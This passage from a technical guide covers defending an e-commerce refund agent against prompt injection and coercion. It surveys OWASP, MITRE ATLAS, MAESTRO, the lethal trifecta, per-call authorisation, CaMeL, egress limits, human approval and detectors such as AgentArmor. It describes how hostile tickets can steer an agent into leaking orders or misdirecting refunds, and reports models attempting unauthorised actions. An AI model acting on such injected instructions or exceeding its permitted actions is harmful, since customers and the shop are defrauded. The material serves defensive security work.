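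The 2% also applies only to attacks the model has some chance of recognising. Statement 5 requires no photograph for damage claims under $50, so the agent has no reason to refuse a false claim if the ticket is plausible. The shop should assume nearly all such claims succeed, and 200 of them at just under $50 would cost almost $10,000.

For the leak at the top of the table, where one success may expose every customer, the chance of at least one success matters more than the average. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. A shop that expected such an attack could not rely on the model to prevent the leak.

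### What OWASP, ATLAS and MAESTRO add

The best-known aids for identifying abuse cases are two catalogues, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications and MITRE ATLAS, and a framework, MAESTRO. All three have a term for the misuse of tools by an intact agent, but some distinguish it from compromise more clearly than others.

More than 100 specialists contributed to OWASP's Top 10 (2025), published on 9 December. Microsoft summarises the first entry, agent goal hijack, as the use of injected instructions or poisoned content to redirect an agent's goals or plans. It summarises the second, "tool misuse and exploitation", as the misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs.

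The tool misuse entry is the closer match to agent coercion. Bhavsar and colleagues explain that it covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. One of their examples contains no disguised instruction, only a lie like the one about the lamp. A customer's administrator tells a software company's agent that a contract has just been renewed, and the agent provides 500 seats on a plan that the customer never bought.

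But the entry is also broader than coercion. It includes ambiguous instructions, which can cause harm without an attacker. Bhavsar and colleagues list seven attack patterns under it, including altering a tool's description and registering a malicious tool under a name similar to a trusted tool's. An altered description counts as compromise under the four questions. A team that records "tool misuse" in its threat model should therefore also record whether the tool was intact.

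In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The new name is more accurate for coercion, because an attacker can use a plugin without compromising it. According to MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, owners may give an agent tools that its users can't reach directly, and an attacker can use those tools through the agent. The refund tool is an example.

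MITRE has a separate entry for tampering, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, in which an attacker compromises a harmless tool already in the agent's environment, for example by changing its description or redirecting its output. The separation is less complete for data theft, since *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers both legitimate tools that an attacker reaches by prompt injection and malicious ones. Its examples include sending an email and updating a customer record, so it matches the top row of the shop's table well. *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers agents whose tools can change or delete data. The refund agent has no such tool, but the support agent in TrendAI's second demonstration had one and used it to encrypt customers' email addresses.

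ATLAS can also help a team judge how seriously to take a technique. The same update introduced a maturity rating, which MITRE bases on the evidence for a technique's use:

- "Feasible" means that it has worked in research.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system.
- "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) presents MAESTRO, which provides a threat modelling procedure as well as a list of threats. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model at the bottom to the "agent ecosystem" of users and business applications at the top. The analyst breaks the system down by layer, defines the agent's capabilities, goals and interactions, and identifies threats within each layer and threats that cross layers. The analyst then assesses likelihood and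 impact, plans mitigations, and keeps monitoring once they are in place.

Huang lists "Agent Tool Misuse", in which someone manipulates agents into using their tools in unintended ways, and "Agent Goal Manipulation" as separate threats. Both are in the top layer, along with threats such as false ratings in an agent marketplace. Malicious code in an agent's software is further down, in the layer for agent frameworks. MAESTRO therefore separates misuse from tampering, but a reader who starts at the bottom layer has to read through many attacks on models, data and servers before reaching threats like the lamp refund.

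The seven layers are a good checklist for the second and third steps of the method because they help a team remember to include data stores, monitoring tools and other agents. But dividing a system into layers may also encourage the component-by-component review that misses coercion, so the search for cross-layer threats is the most important part for finding it. Huang's main example of such a threat starts with an intruder who exploits a server and then poisons the agent's data. Analysts also need to consider cross-layer attacks that start with an ordinary ticket.

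Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the industry body released for open peer review in June, expands MAESTRO's seven layers to ten. The ten layers follow the reference architecture in the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which has separate groups of layers for an agent's knowledge, actions and governance. The announcement describes "compromised" agents as insider threats with legitimate credentials. A coerced agent also has legitimate credentials, so teams that adopt the new version may need to add the distinction between coercion and compromise themselves.

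| | Name for misuse by an intact agent | Where tampered tools go | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Tool misuse and exploitation | Partly under the same name | Prompting abuse cases |
| MITRE ATLAS | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Mostly under AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Naming techniques and judging the evidence for them |
| MAESTRO (2025 version) | Agent Tool Misuse | In a separate layer | Listing components and sources |

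A team does not have to choose one of these. OWASP's guide deliberately follows no single methodology because methodologies can put newcomers off, but it recommends that practitioners find one that suits them and points them to MAESTRO. None of the three can supply the shop's eight statements, which depend on what the shop sells and how generous it wants to be.

### What the method cannot find

The seven steps combine older techniques, and the combination is untested. Its results can only be as good as the lists that go into it. If nobody on the team knows that the order record includes a gift message, no abuse case will start there. The lists also go out of date, so someone has to repeat the pairing whenever a developer adds a source or sink. For example, letting the refund agent keep notes between tickets adds a source, and giving it a tool for issuing gift cards adds a sink.

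The statements can also be wrong. If the shop forgets to say that customers must return an undamaged item before getting a refund, the analysis will treat a refund without a return as correct. The crushed gift box remains a matter of opinion until someone adds a statement about packaging. The team also won't find a harm that it doesn't count as harm. A shop that cared only about its own money might leave out the fraudulent emails because their victims are its customers.

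Checking pairs of actions finds short combinations, but it can miss a fraud spread over several weeks. If the attacker uses a different account and makes a small, plausible claim each time, each ticket passes every check the shop can make. The table lists the false claim, but the shop can't use it to identify which honest-looking customers are working together.

An abuse case also shows only that a harmful action is possible. The shop has to attack its own agent in a test environment to learn whether this model, with these instructions, would email a stranger 20,000 orders or stop after the first. A good result would apply only until the shop changes the model.

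## Limiting what a steered agent can do

A test shows only how one model handled one set of hostile tickets. Training and other defences inside the model make attacks succeed less often but don't stop them all, so the shop also needs limits that hold after an attack has succeeded. These limits belong in the harness, the tools and the payment service. Most of them also block some useful actions.

### Breaking up a dangerous combination

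Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

The attacker's instructions arrive in untrusted content, the agent collects private data, and an outside connection carries it away. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails. Willison thinks removing one is the only reliable protection. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He also warns that people can combine all three by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, and that a single tool can contain all three. One GitHub connector could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

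The trifecta describes data theft, so it doesn't cover a refund to the wrong card. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers more kinds of harm. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something outside itself or communicate externally.

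An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. Someone has to approve its actions, or the owner needs another reliable way to validate them.

In Meta's example, a spam message could steer an email assistant into forwarding the contents of a person's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from any real inbox, or require a person to check new messages to untrusted recipients before it sends them. Each choice blocks the attack but makes the assistant less useful. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

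The refund agent has all three properties. It has to read tickets, and it needs order records to check refund requests, so the shop has to restrict what it can do. Meta's rule allows this. In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant keeps its booking tool, but a person confirms each booking.

The rule counts an agent's properties rather than the harm it could do. Suppose the shop had a second agent that answered general questions by email and couldn't see orders. It would arguably satisfy the rule, but a stranger could still steer it into sending fraudulent messages in the shop's name. Meta presents the rule as protection against the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says it doesn't address spam, agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that removing one element of the trifecta may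 help in higher-risk uses, but advises deployers to weigh the loss of usefulness.

### Matching privileges to the author

David C's design rule also limits what a steered agent can do. Under this rule, an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the content it is processing. The model can't enforce the rule on itself, because an attacker might persuade it not to. The harness or a credential service has to reduce the agent's access before the content reaches the model.

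OpenAI's enterprise guide describes a system that could do this. When someone gives the agent a task, the system creates a token tied to that person and to the running agent. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. Much like the capabilities that Semgrep recommends, the refund agent's credentials would cover only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket. They would expire when the agent closed the ticket.

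The rule becomes very restrictive when an agent reads text from many people. To be safe, the agent should keep only the privileges that all of them share, so an agent that reads the open web would have only those of an anonymous stranger. The Frontier Model Forum sees a similar problem with granting permissions for one task and revoking them immediately afterwards. Much of an agent's value comes from recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day, which need the same access each time.

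Meta takes the opposite approach for a hypothetical coding agent that works on an organisation's internal systems. The agent would keep its access to production systems, and a filter would remove content according to who wrote it. A person could review material the filter had wrongly blocked. This suits an agent that can do its job with only colleagues' text, but not a support agent, which has to read what strangers write.

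The shop also has to make an exception to David C's rule for the refund tool, and then check each use of it.

### Checking the arguments of each call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examines how much checking popular agent software does by default. It distinguishes capability gates, which determine which tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. A capability gate gives the refund agent its refund tool. A check on the format of the arguments would reject a word entered as the amount, but would accept a stranger's card as the payee.

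Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three products:

- **LangChain and its companion LangGraph**, which developers use to build agents, look up the tool that the model named, usually check the format of the arguments, and run the tool. A developer can add human approval, but it isn't the default.
- **LlamaIndex**, a similar product, checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments.
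- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit**, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, limits an agent to a fixed list of actions and to whatever its key allows. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other values that the model supplied.

LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe all had capability gates, but none authorised the values in each call by default. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that called for changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. A companion test reproduced the result in LlamaIndex. The finding about Stripe comes only from its public code, so the company's servers may add checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim a CVE for any of the three, since their design leaves authorisation to the developer who builds the agent.

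His remedy, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program between the model and the tools. For each call, it goes through these steps:

1. Check that the tool is on the owner's list.
2. Check that restricted arguments, such as the payee, have permitted values.
3. For payments and refunds, check that the amount is a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the action needs protection against repeats, check that the request carries a trusted key for that purpose.
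5. Allow the call only if it has passed every check, and treat any error as a refusal.

The permitted values must come from a source that the model can't influence. If the model helps compile the list of payees, text that misleads it about a payment could also mislead it about the list.

ScopeGate blocked the payout that LangChain had made. It also blocked all 48 calls that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to bypass it. He then had a model attack it for 40 rounds, with the reason for each refusal as feedback, and none of the 29 unauthorised calls got through. One serious bug in an earlier version made it accept "not a number", a special value that software uses for undefined results, as a valid amount. Persuading a model doesn't change a limit enforced outside it, but that limit can still have ordinary software bugs.

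This evidence is promising, but the test was small, used simulated payments and was run by the product's own designer. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but it could have done so by luck even if its true error rate were one in four. The case for having some check of this kind is stronger than the case for ScopeGate itself. In a related test of 27 models, the inexpensive ones attempted an unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the flagship models. A shop with 500 tickets a day has a clear financial reason to choose an inexpensive model.

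The payout example is also easier than refunds, because a merchant has one correct account. The right card for a refund depends on the order, so the shop's check would have to look up each payment record. It would also need a running total, because ScopeGate's ceiling applies to one call at a time and would allow ten refunds of $150. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For the shop, that means the payment service, which can apply the rule even to requests that bypass the harness.

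### CaMeL and the separation of planning from reading

A payee check works because the shop already has a record of the right answer. CaMeL, a design from 2025, also covers values that the agent finds along the way, because it tracks where each one came from. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as a system that turns a user's command into code in a restricted, Python-like language and runs this code in its own interpreter. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain the approach with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe:

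1. **A trusted plan.** One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, which reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails the result to John Doe. The model hasn't seen the calendar, so an instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient.
2. **Quarantined reading.** When the program reaches the formatting step, it gives the calendar text to a separate model that has no tools. The planning model can refer to the result by a name, such as *x*, but never reads it.
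3. **Labels.** The interpreter records the origin of every piece of data as the program runs. It would know, for example, that *x* came from the calendar and John Doe's address from the user.
4. **A policy check.** Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the call against the owner's security policy. A policy might allow calendar text in an email to a colleague, but refuse to use an address that came from a stranger's message.

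An ordinary program does the labelling and checking, so this protection doesn't depend on a model detecting an attack. CaMeL comes close to the authorisation step that Shi and colleagues asked for, one that takes into account where the agent's information came from.

An attacker can still have some influence when the plan is fixed in advance. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of the email to John Doe, because the plan sets the steps and the recipient but the content has to come from the calendar. Someone also has to write the policies, and a fixed plan makes the agent less flexible. Some tasks, such as finding out why a program crashed, depend on choosing each step after reading the result of the last.

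CaMeL also assumes that the request is trusted. That is reasonable when an assistant works for the person typing, but the refund agent takes its requests from customers. If the planning model worked from the ticket, a dishonest customer would dictate the plan.

The shop could avoid this by writing a single plan itself for all tickets. A model without tools would read each ticket and return only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, such as "broken". An ordinary program would then confirm that the order belongs to the customer and send the refund to the card in the payment record. A hidden instruction could do very little. But a customer who falsely says that a lamp is broken would still get a refund, because the model would return "broken" as the reason.

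### Six published patterns

CaMeL is an example of what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the code-then-execute pattern, one of six ways to build an agent that resists prompt injection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
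|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action the agent picks |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | The content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | The answer for the attacker's own document |
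| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, another reads untrusted text, and ordinary software passes values between them | The values taken from the text |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program, which calls tools and restricted models | The content that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has turned it into, for example, a database query | The query |

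Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of application. For a customer service chatbot, they choose the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. Their example action-selector chatbot can retrieve a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the page for changing a password. It can't make payments, and it is very hard to misuse.

They openly accept this trade-off. They think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they look for narrower agents that are still useful. Under their principle, the refund agent could prepare a refund for someone else to approve but couldn't pay it, because the ticket would then be triggering the payment. A shop that wants automatic refunds has to let untrusted input trigger one consequential action, and then restrict that action as tightly as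 it can.

### Limiting where data can go

Egress limits restrict where an agent can send data. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, his running commentary on such attacks, considers outside communication generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. The obvious method is a list of approved addresses, but he records several lists that leaked:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own service. An attacker with an account there could have the agent upload a user's files to that account.
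- The default list for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a site that anyone can use to record incoming requests.
- Salesforce's Agentforce trusted a web domain that had expired, and researchers registered it themselves.

In each case, the agent sent data only to an approved address, and an outsider could collect it there.

OpenAI's Safe Url uses a different test and is meant to stop leaks like EchoLeak's, in which the software requests a web address containing the stolen data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites is a poor defence, partly because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

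Safe Url therefore checks whether the exact address was already public. OpenAI's crawler, a program that records public web pages, has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has already seen is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. The agent can open such an address automatically. For any other address, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

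Safe Url interrupts users more often, because some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and OpenAI then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. It also protects only against leaks through the URL. It doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy or stop them from steering the agent.

*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls OpenAI's method a significant improvement but not a complete fix. The post is from Embrace The Red, a blog that had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023. An agent can still leak small amounts of information through which public pages it visits. The method also protects only the products that use it, and OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked an earlier version of the check.

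ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released to personal accounts in June 2026, is stricter and limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's security chief says it is meant for people at higher risk and makes ChatGPT less capable. Willison likes the design because no model makes the decision. He infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

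The refund agent doesn't browse the web, so its main way to send data out is the email tool. The shop can remove the recipient's address from the tool's arguments and have the harness fill in the one on the customer's account. This does little to limit the agent's legitimate work, because it was only meant to email the customer. It is also simpler than checking addresses, since the model no longer supplies them.

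### Human approval

Many of these designs ask a person to approve actions that are too risky to automate. The evidence on how carefully people check is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. As Anthropic acknowledges, most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones people would catch.

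Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, and developers might take more care with their own code. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Users do reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some must simply want something different, but people probably think harder about a few meaningful decisions than about a long series of small ones.

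Even an attentive approver can make a bad decision if the approval prompt leaves out the real action. In Aviv and colleagues' camera example, the user approved a higher spending limit because the agent described it as headroom. OpenAI's enterprise guide says reviewers should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. For a refund, "Send $150 to a card that has never paid for an order?" is a much better question than "Allow the refund tool?", if a program fills in the details from the shop's records.

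Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. Apollo Research also attacked it with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without such safeguards.

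Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation and notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. OpenAI's enterprise guide treats such judgements as advisory and says they should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

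Having a person approve everything would defeat the point of the shop's agent. At two minutes each, 500 tickets a day would take almost 17 hours. Approval makes more sense for rare exceptions, such as a customer whose original card has expired. It would help less with the broken lamp, because the approver can't see it either.

### What industry and governments recommend

The main official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance that six cyber security agencies released on 1 May 2026. The agencies are CISA, which is the US civilian cyber security agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. According to the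 Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary (2026), it advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks, with strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published in June, also recommends minimal access, monitoring and confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It recommends firm limits outside the model's reasoning, such as restricted tools and network connections, and says robust security shouldn't rely only on detecting attacks. It recommends adding classifiers because firm limits by themselves may not balance security and usefulness well.

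The two differ most over how much an agent should be allowed to do. The agencies would keep agents to low-risk tasks. The Forum leaves deployers to weigh security against usefulness, and thinks some skilled users can reasonably accept more risk. This is partly because the agencies write for governments and critical infrastructure operators as well as ordinary businesses, while the Forum represents companies that develop the models.

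The Forum is also more doubtful about human oversight than the agencies' summary, which lists it as a requirement. It warns that prompts which people click through may create an "illusion of oversight", and that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. It suggests that oversight may move towards supervising whole workflows, with people stepping in only for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions. Anthropic's experiment supports the warning but didn't test workflow-level supervision.

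A shop that followed the agencies might first let its agent answer questions and draft replies, then add small refunds, and raise the refund cap only if the results were good. One that followed the Forum might start with refunds if the payment service enforced firm limits. OpenAI's enterprise guide is closer to the agencies. It recommends limiting an agent to a clearly defined purpose at first and expanding its capabilities as the team gains evidence that the limits work.

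### The refund agent with limits

The shop can put most of its written purpose into three changes:

- Customers log in to submit a ticket, and the agent's credentials cover only that customer's orders.
- The payment service sends refunds only to the payment method that paid for the order. The total for an order can't exceed $150 or what the customer paid, whichever is lower.
- The email tool writes only to the address on the customer's account.

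The payment rule alone greatly reduces what an organised attacker can take. Suppose an attacker has ten real orders and sends 200 hostile tickets, all of which succeed. Under the original permissions, each ticket could send $150 from any customer's order to the attacker's card, for a total of $30,000. If refunds go only to the original payment method, the attacker can collect only on their own ten orders, for at most $1,500, or $400 if the orders were for $40 teapots.

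However, the payment rule alone limits the attacker's gain more than the shop's loss. The attacker could still use the other 190 tickets to make the agent refund strangers' orders to those strangers' cards. The attacker would get nothing, but the shop would lose up to $28,500 and might find it awkward to ask for the money back. The restricted credentials prevent this if the refund tool also uses them, because the agent can then no longer open a stranger's order.

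With all three changes in place, the cases in the shop's threat model look like this:

| Case | What limits it now | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Many customers' orders emailed to an outsider | Restricted credentials and email | None by this route |
| Many orders refunded to one card | Restricted credentials and the payment rule | Refunds on the attacker's own orders |
| Attacker's text sent to many addresses | Restricted email | The attacker can email only themselves |
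| False claim of damage | The price paid and the $150 cap | Up to $150 per order |
| False report that a parcel was lost | The same | Up to $150 per order |
| False claim that a refund never arrived | The running total for the order | None, if the customer has already had the full amount back |
| False report that a parcel arrived | Nothing | The customer loses the price of the order |

These limits also inconvenience some honest customers. A customer whose card has expired can't get an automatic refund. Nor can someone who received a teapot as a present, because the order belongs to the person who bought it. If a refund really did fail, the running total will block a second attempt. A member of staff has to handle all these cases, and the shop has to make sure that the staff don't become an easier target than the agent.

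The shop could reduce the remaining loss by limiting each customer's refunds, as OpenAI suggests for support agents. A limit of $300 a month would cut the attacker's $1,500 to $300, but it would also delay a full refund for a customer whose entire $600 delivery arrived broken. If the shop instead limited its total daily refunds, an attacker could use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting.

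These limits don't help when a courier falsely reports that a parcel arrived, because the harm comes from the agent refusing to pay. The shop could let customers appeal to a person, which would help those who complain.

A lying customer can also still get a refund for the $90 lamp, because the refund passes every check. Large-scale fraud is now harder, since every false claim needs a real purchase. An attacker who wants more than $1,500 has to buy more goods, perhaps through several accounts, and get refunds while keeping them.

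## Detecting and responding when every action was authorised

The new limits don't prevent all coercion, so the shop also needs to notice it and repair the damage. Its existing security monitoring probably won't help much, because it is designed to detect other attacks.

### What conventional monitoring looks for

Zenity describes three standard kinds of tool:

- **Identity and access management (IAM)** tracks which people and programs may use which resources, and enforces those rules.
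- **Endpoint detection and response (EDR)** watches the programs running on a computer for malicious behaviour, such as known exploits.
- **Data-loss prevention (DLP)** watches for sensitive data leaving through channels such as file transfers.

Suppose the refund agent still has its original permissions, and a ticket steers it into emailing another customer's order to a stranger. The agent uses its own valid credential, which IAM allows to read orders and send email. EDR detects only the harness running as usual. DLP might block a file of 20,000 addresses, but a single order confirmation looks like the hundreds of others the shop sends. The false claim about the lamp gives these tools even less to flag, because no data leaves the shop.

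They are more useful against compromise, because a thief with the agent's payment key may connect from an unfamiliar network, and an intruder who changes the email tool has to alter a file.

A SIEM, a system that collects and correlates events from other tools, could connect the order look-up with the email that followed. Acalvio's *AI Agent Security Risks When Agents Are Manipulated* (2026), a vendor's article, points out that many companies also run one. Zenity's argument that conventional tools cannot observe the relationship between two permitted actions is therefore too strong. But every legitimate ticket also involves a look-up followed by an email. To tell an attack from a legitimate ticket, an analyst needs to know what text led to the email and whether the task called for it.

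### Signs of steering

An action that doesn't follow from the task is the most direct sign. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, use a separate model to check each tool call that an agent proposes:

1. Does the tool suit the agent's role?
2. Does the goal of the call match what the user asked for?
3. Do the arguments, such as an email's recipient, match the people and things in the request?

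The checking model receives the owner's instructions, the user's request and a short summary of earlier steps, but no raw outside content, so instructions hidden in that content can't easily steer it. If a call fails the check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to propose another. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and the agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell by 1.45% on average. However, the replacement call runs without a second check, and the tests used hand-written attacks, not ones that a program had refined against this defence.

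Like AgentTracer, AgentVisor relies partly on the request being honest, so the shop would have to check the refund agent's calls against its own written statements instead.

Failed calls are another sign of an attack. David C recommends responding to them because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. TrendAI's researchers, for instance, needed seven versions of one ticket. The shop's new limits make failed calls a more useful signal, because any request for another customer's order will fail under the restricted credentials and the shop can log the failure. Some honest tickets will also cause failures, for example when someone who received a present quotes the buyer's order number, but five failures from one account in an hour would still deserve attention. The shop won't see these failures if the attacker practises on a similar agent elsewhere.

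The shop can also plant decoy records, passwords or tools that no legitimate task requires. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes fake tools that a developer lists alongside an agent's real ones, so that any call to them is a warning. Acalvio, which sells decoys, says contact with one can provide "high-confidence evidence" of misuse.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this claim on small models that played the attacker, so the results apply only loosely to an owner's agent under an outsider's influence. In two early sessions, the model ignored every decoy because it could reach a real leaked key. Ghifiardi then ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions:

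| Condition | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 | 0 |
| Leak replaced with a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak, and the decoy added detection. In a separate run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the decoy key instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating decoy use as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with measures that are easy to undo, such as a 15-minute block.

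A few invented orders in the shop's records would expose an agent that had got past its restricted credentials and was reading every order, but they wouldn't expose a request for one real customer's order or a lie about a lamp.

### Following data through the agent's trace

An agent's trace is the record of one run, including its prompts, tool calls and results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, analyse the trace much as a compiler analyses a program, to find data that flows from an untrusted source to a sink. Their system works in five steps:

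1. It turns the trace into a graph, with a node for each prompt, tool, argument and result.
2. A language model infers which earlier items led to the choice of tool and to each argument, and the system links them.
3. A registry labels tools and data by confidentiality (how secret they are) and integrity (how far to trust them).
4. The labels pass along the links. An item with several sources gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them.
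5. Before a tool runs, the system checks the labels. It stops the run if secret data would reach a less secret destination, or if untrusted data would determine something that requires trusted data.

If a ticket supplied the address for an email about someone else's order, the address would have low integrity and the system could stop the email.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, it caught 93% of successful attacks on average and wrongly stopped 2.6% of harmless runs, cutting the attack success rate from 28% to 4%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, it caught 85% of attacks and wrongly stopped 8% of harmless runs. In a comparison on the same benchmark, CaMeL blocked every attack, but agents using it completed only 48% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 72% with AgentArmor and 73% with no defence.

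AgentArmor took about 21 seconds per run, which is acceptable for answering support tickets. A more serious weakness is that the language model it uses to infer the links can be wrong. It also caught only 40% of attacks in which the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, because it treated the document as trusted on the user's word. The refund agent is always in a similar position, since the shop has told it to act on what customers write. Wang and colleagues offer a stricter setting that treats such documents as untrusted, but it also blocks more legitimate work.

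### One coerced ticket in 500

Detection rates like these can be misleading because most tickets are honest. Suppose one of the day's 500 tickets coerces the refund agent, and the shop has a detector that catches 95% of coerced tickets and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. On an average day, the detector raises:

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms
- 499 × 0.02 = 9.98 false alarms

That is about ten false alarms for each true one, so the probability that a flagged ticket is coerced is 0.95 / (0.95 + 9.98), or about 9%. AgentArmor's rates for GPT-4o would give about 14 false alarms for each true one.

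Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts his point that a detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. To keep false alarms from outnumbering true ones, the shop's detector could flag no more than about one honest ticket in 525.

Existing detectors fall far short of this. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated that 89% of one prompt injection detector's alarms would be correct if 1 in 10 inputs were attacks, but only 7% if 1 in 1,000 were. The detector also wrongly flagged about a third of a deliberately difficult set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. Adjusting its threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because it assigned high confidence scores to most of its mistakes.

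If the shop automatically blocked every flagged ticket, it would turn away about ten honest customers a day to stop one attack. With refunds capped at $150, blocking would save at most 0.95 × $150, or about $143 a day. It would therefore lose money if each wrongly refused customer cost the shop more than about $14. In Ying and colleagues' tests with no attack under way, a detector that ended the run at every alarm cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 85% to 40%.

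It would be better to hold flagged refunds for staff to review than to block them automatically, since a short delay does honest customers little harm. Reviewing 11 alarms a day at five minutes each would take just under an hour, although the reviewer might become careless because nine out of ten alarms are false. Automatic blocking makes more sense for rare actions whose harm is severe or permanent, such as sending order details to an unfamiliar address.

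If an organised attack made 200 of the 500 tickets hostile, the same detector would raise 190 true alarms and only 6 false ones. The number of alarms is therefore more informative than any single alarm. The detector would raise about 11 alarms on an ordinary day and rarely more than 20, so a jump to 50 would justify suspending automatic refunds.

The 95% detection rate is optimistic, because a plausible lie may contain nothing a detector could flag, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually evaded the detectors they tested.

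### The records an investigator needs

After a conventional incident, as Microsoft explains, responders can replay the input, watch the same fault occur and prove that a patch fixes it. A model may respond differently to the same prompt the next day. Investigators therefore need a record of what happened at the time, and for the refund agent it should include:

- the full input to the model at each step, with the origin of each part, such as the shop's instructions, the ticket, a photograph or a gift message
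- the model's full output, including any tool calls that the harness refused
- each tool call, with its exact arguments, the time and the credential it used
- the result of each call, and which later steps used that result
- any change to the agent's memory, and any messages between agents
- the versions of the model, instructions and tool descriptions in use

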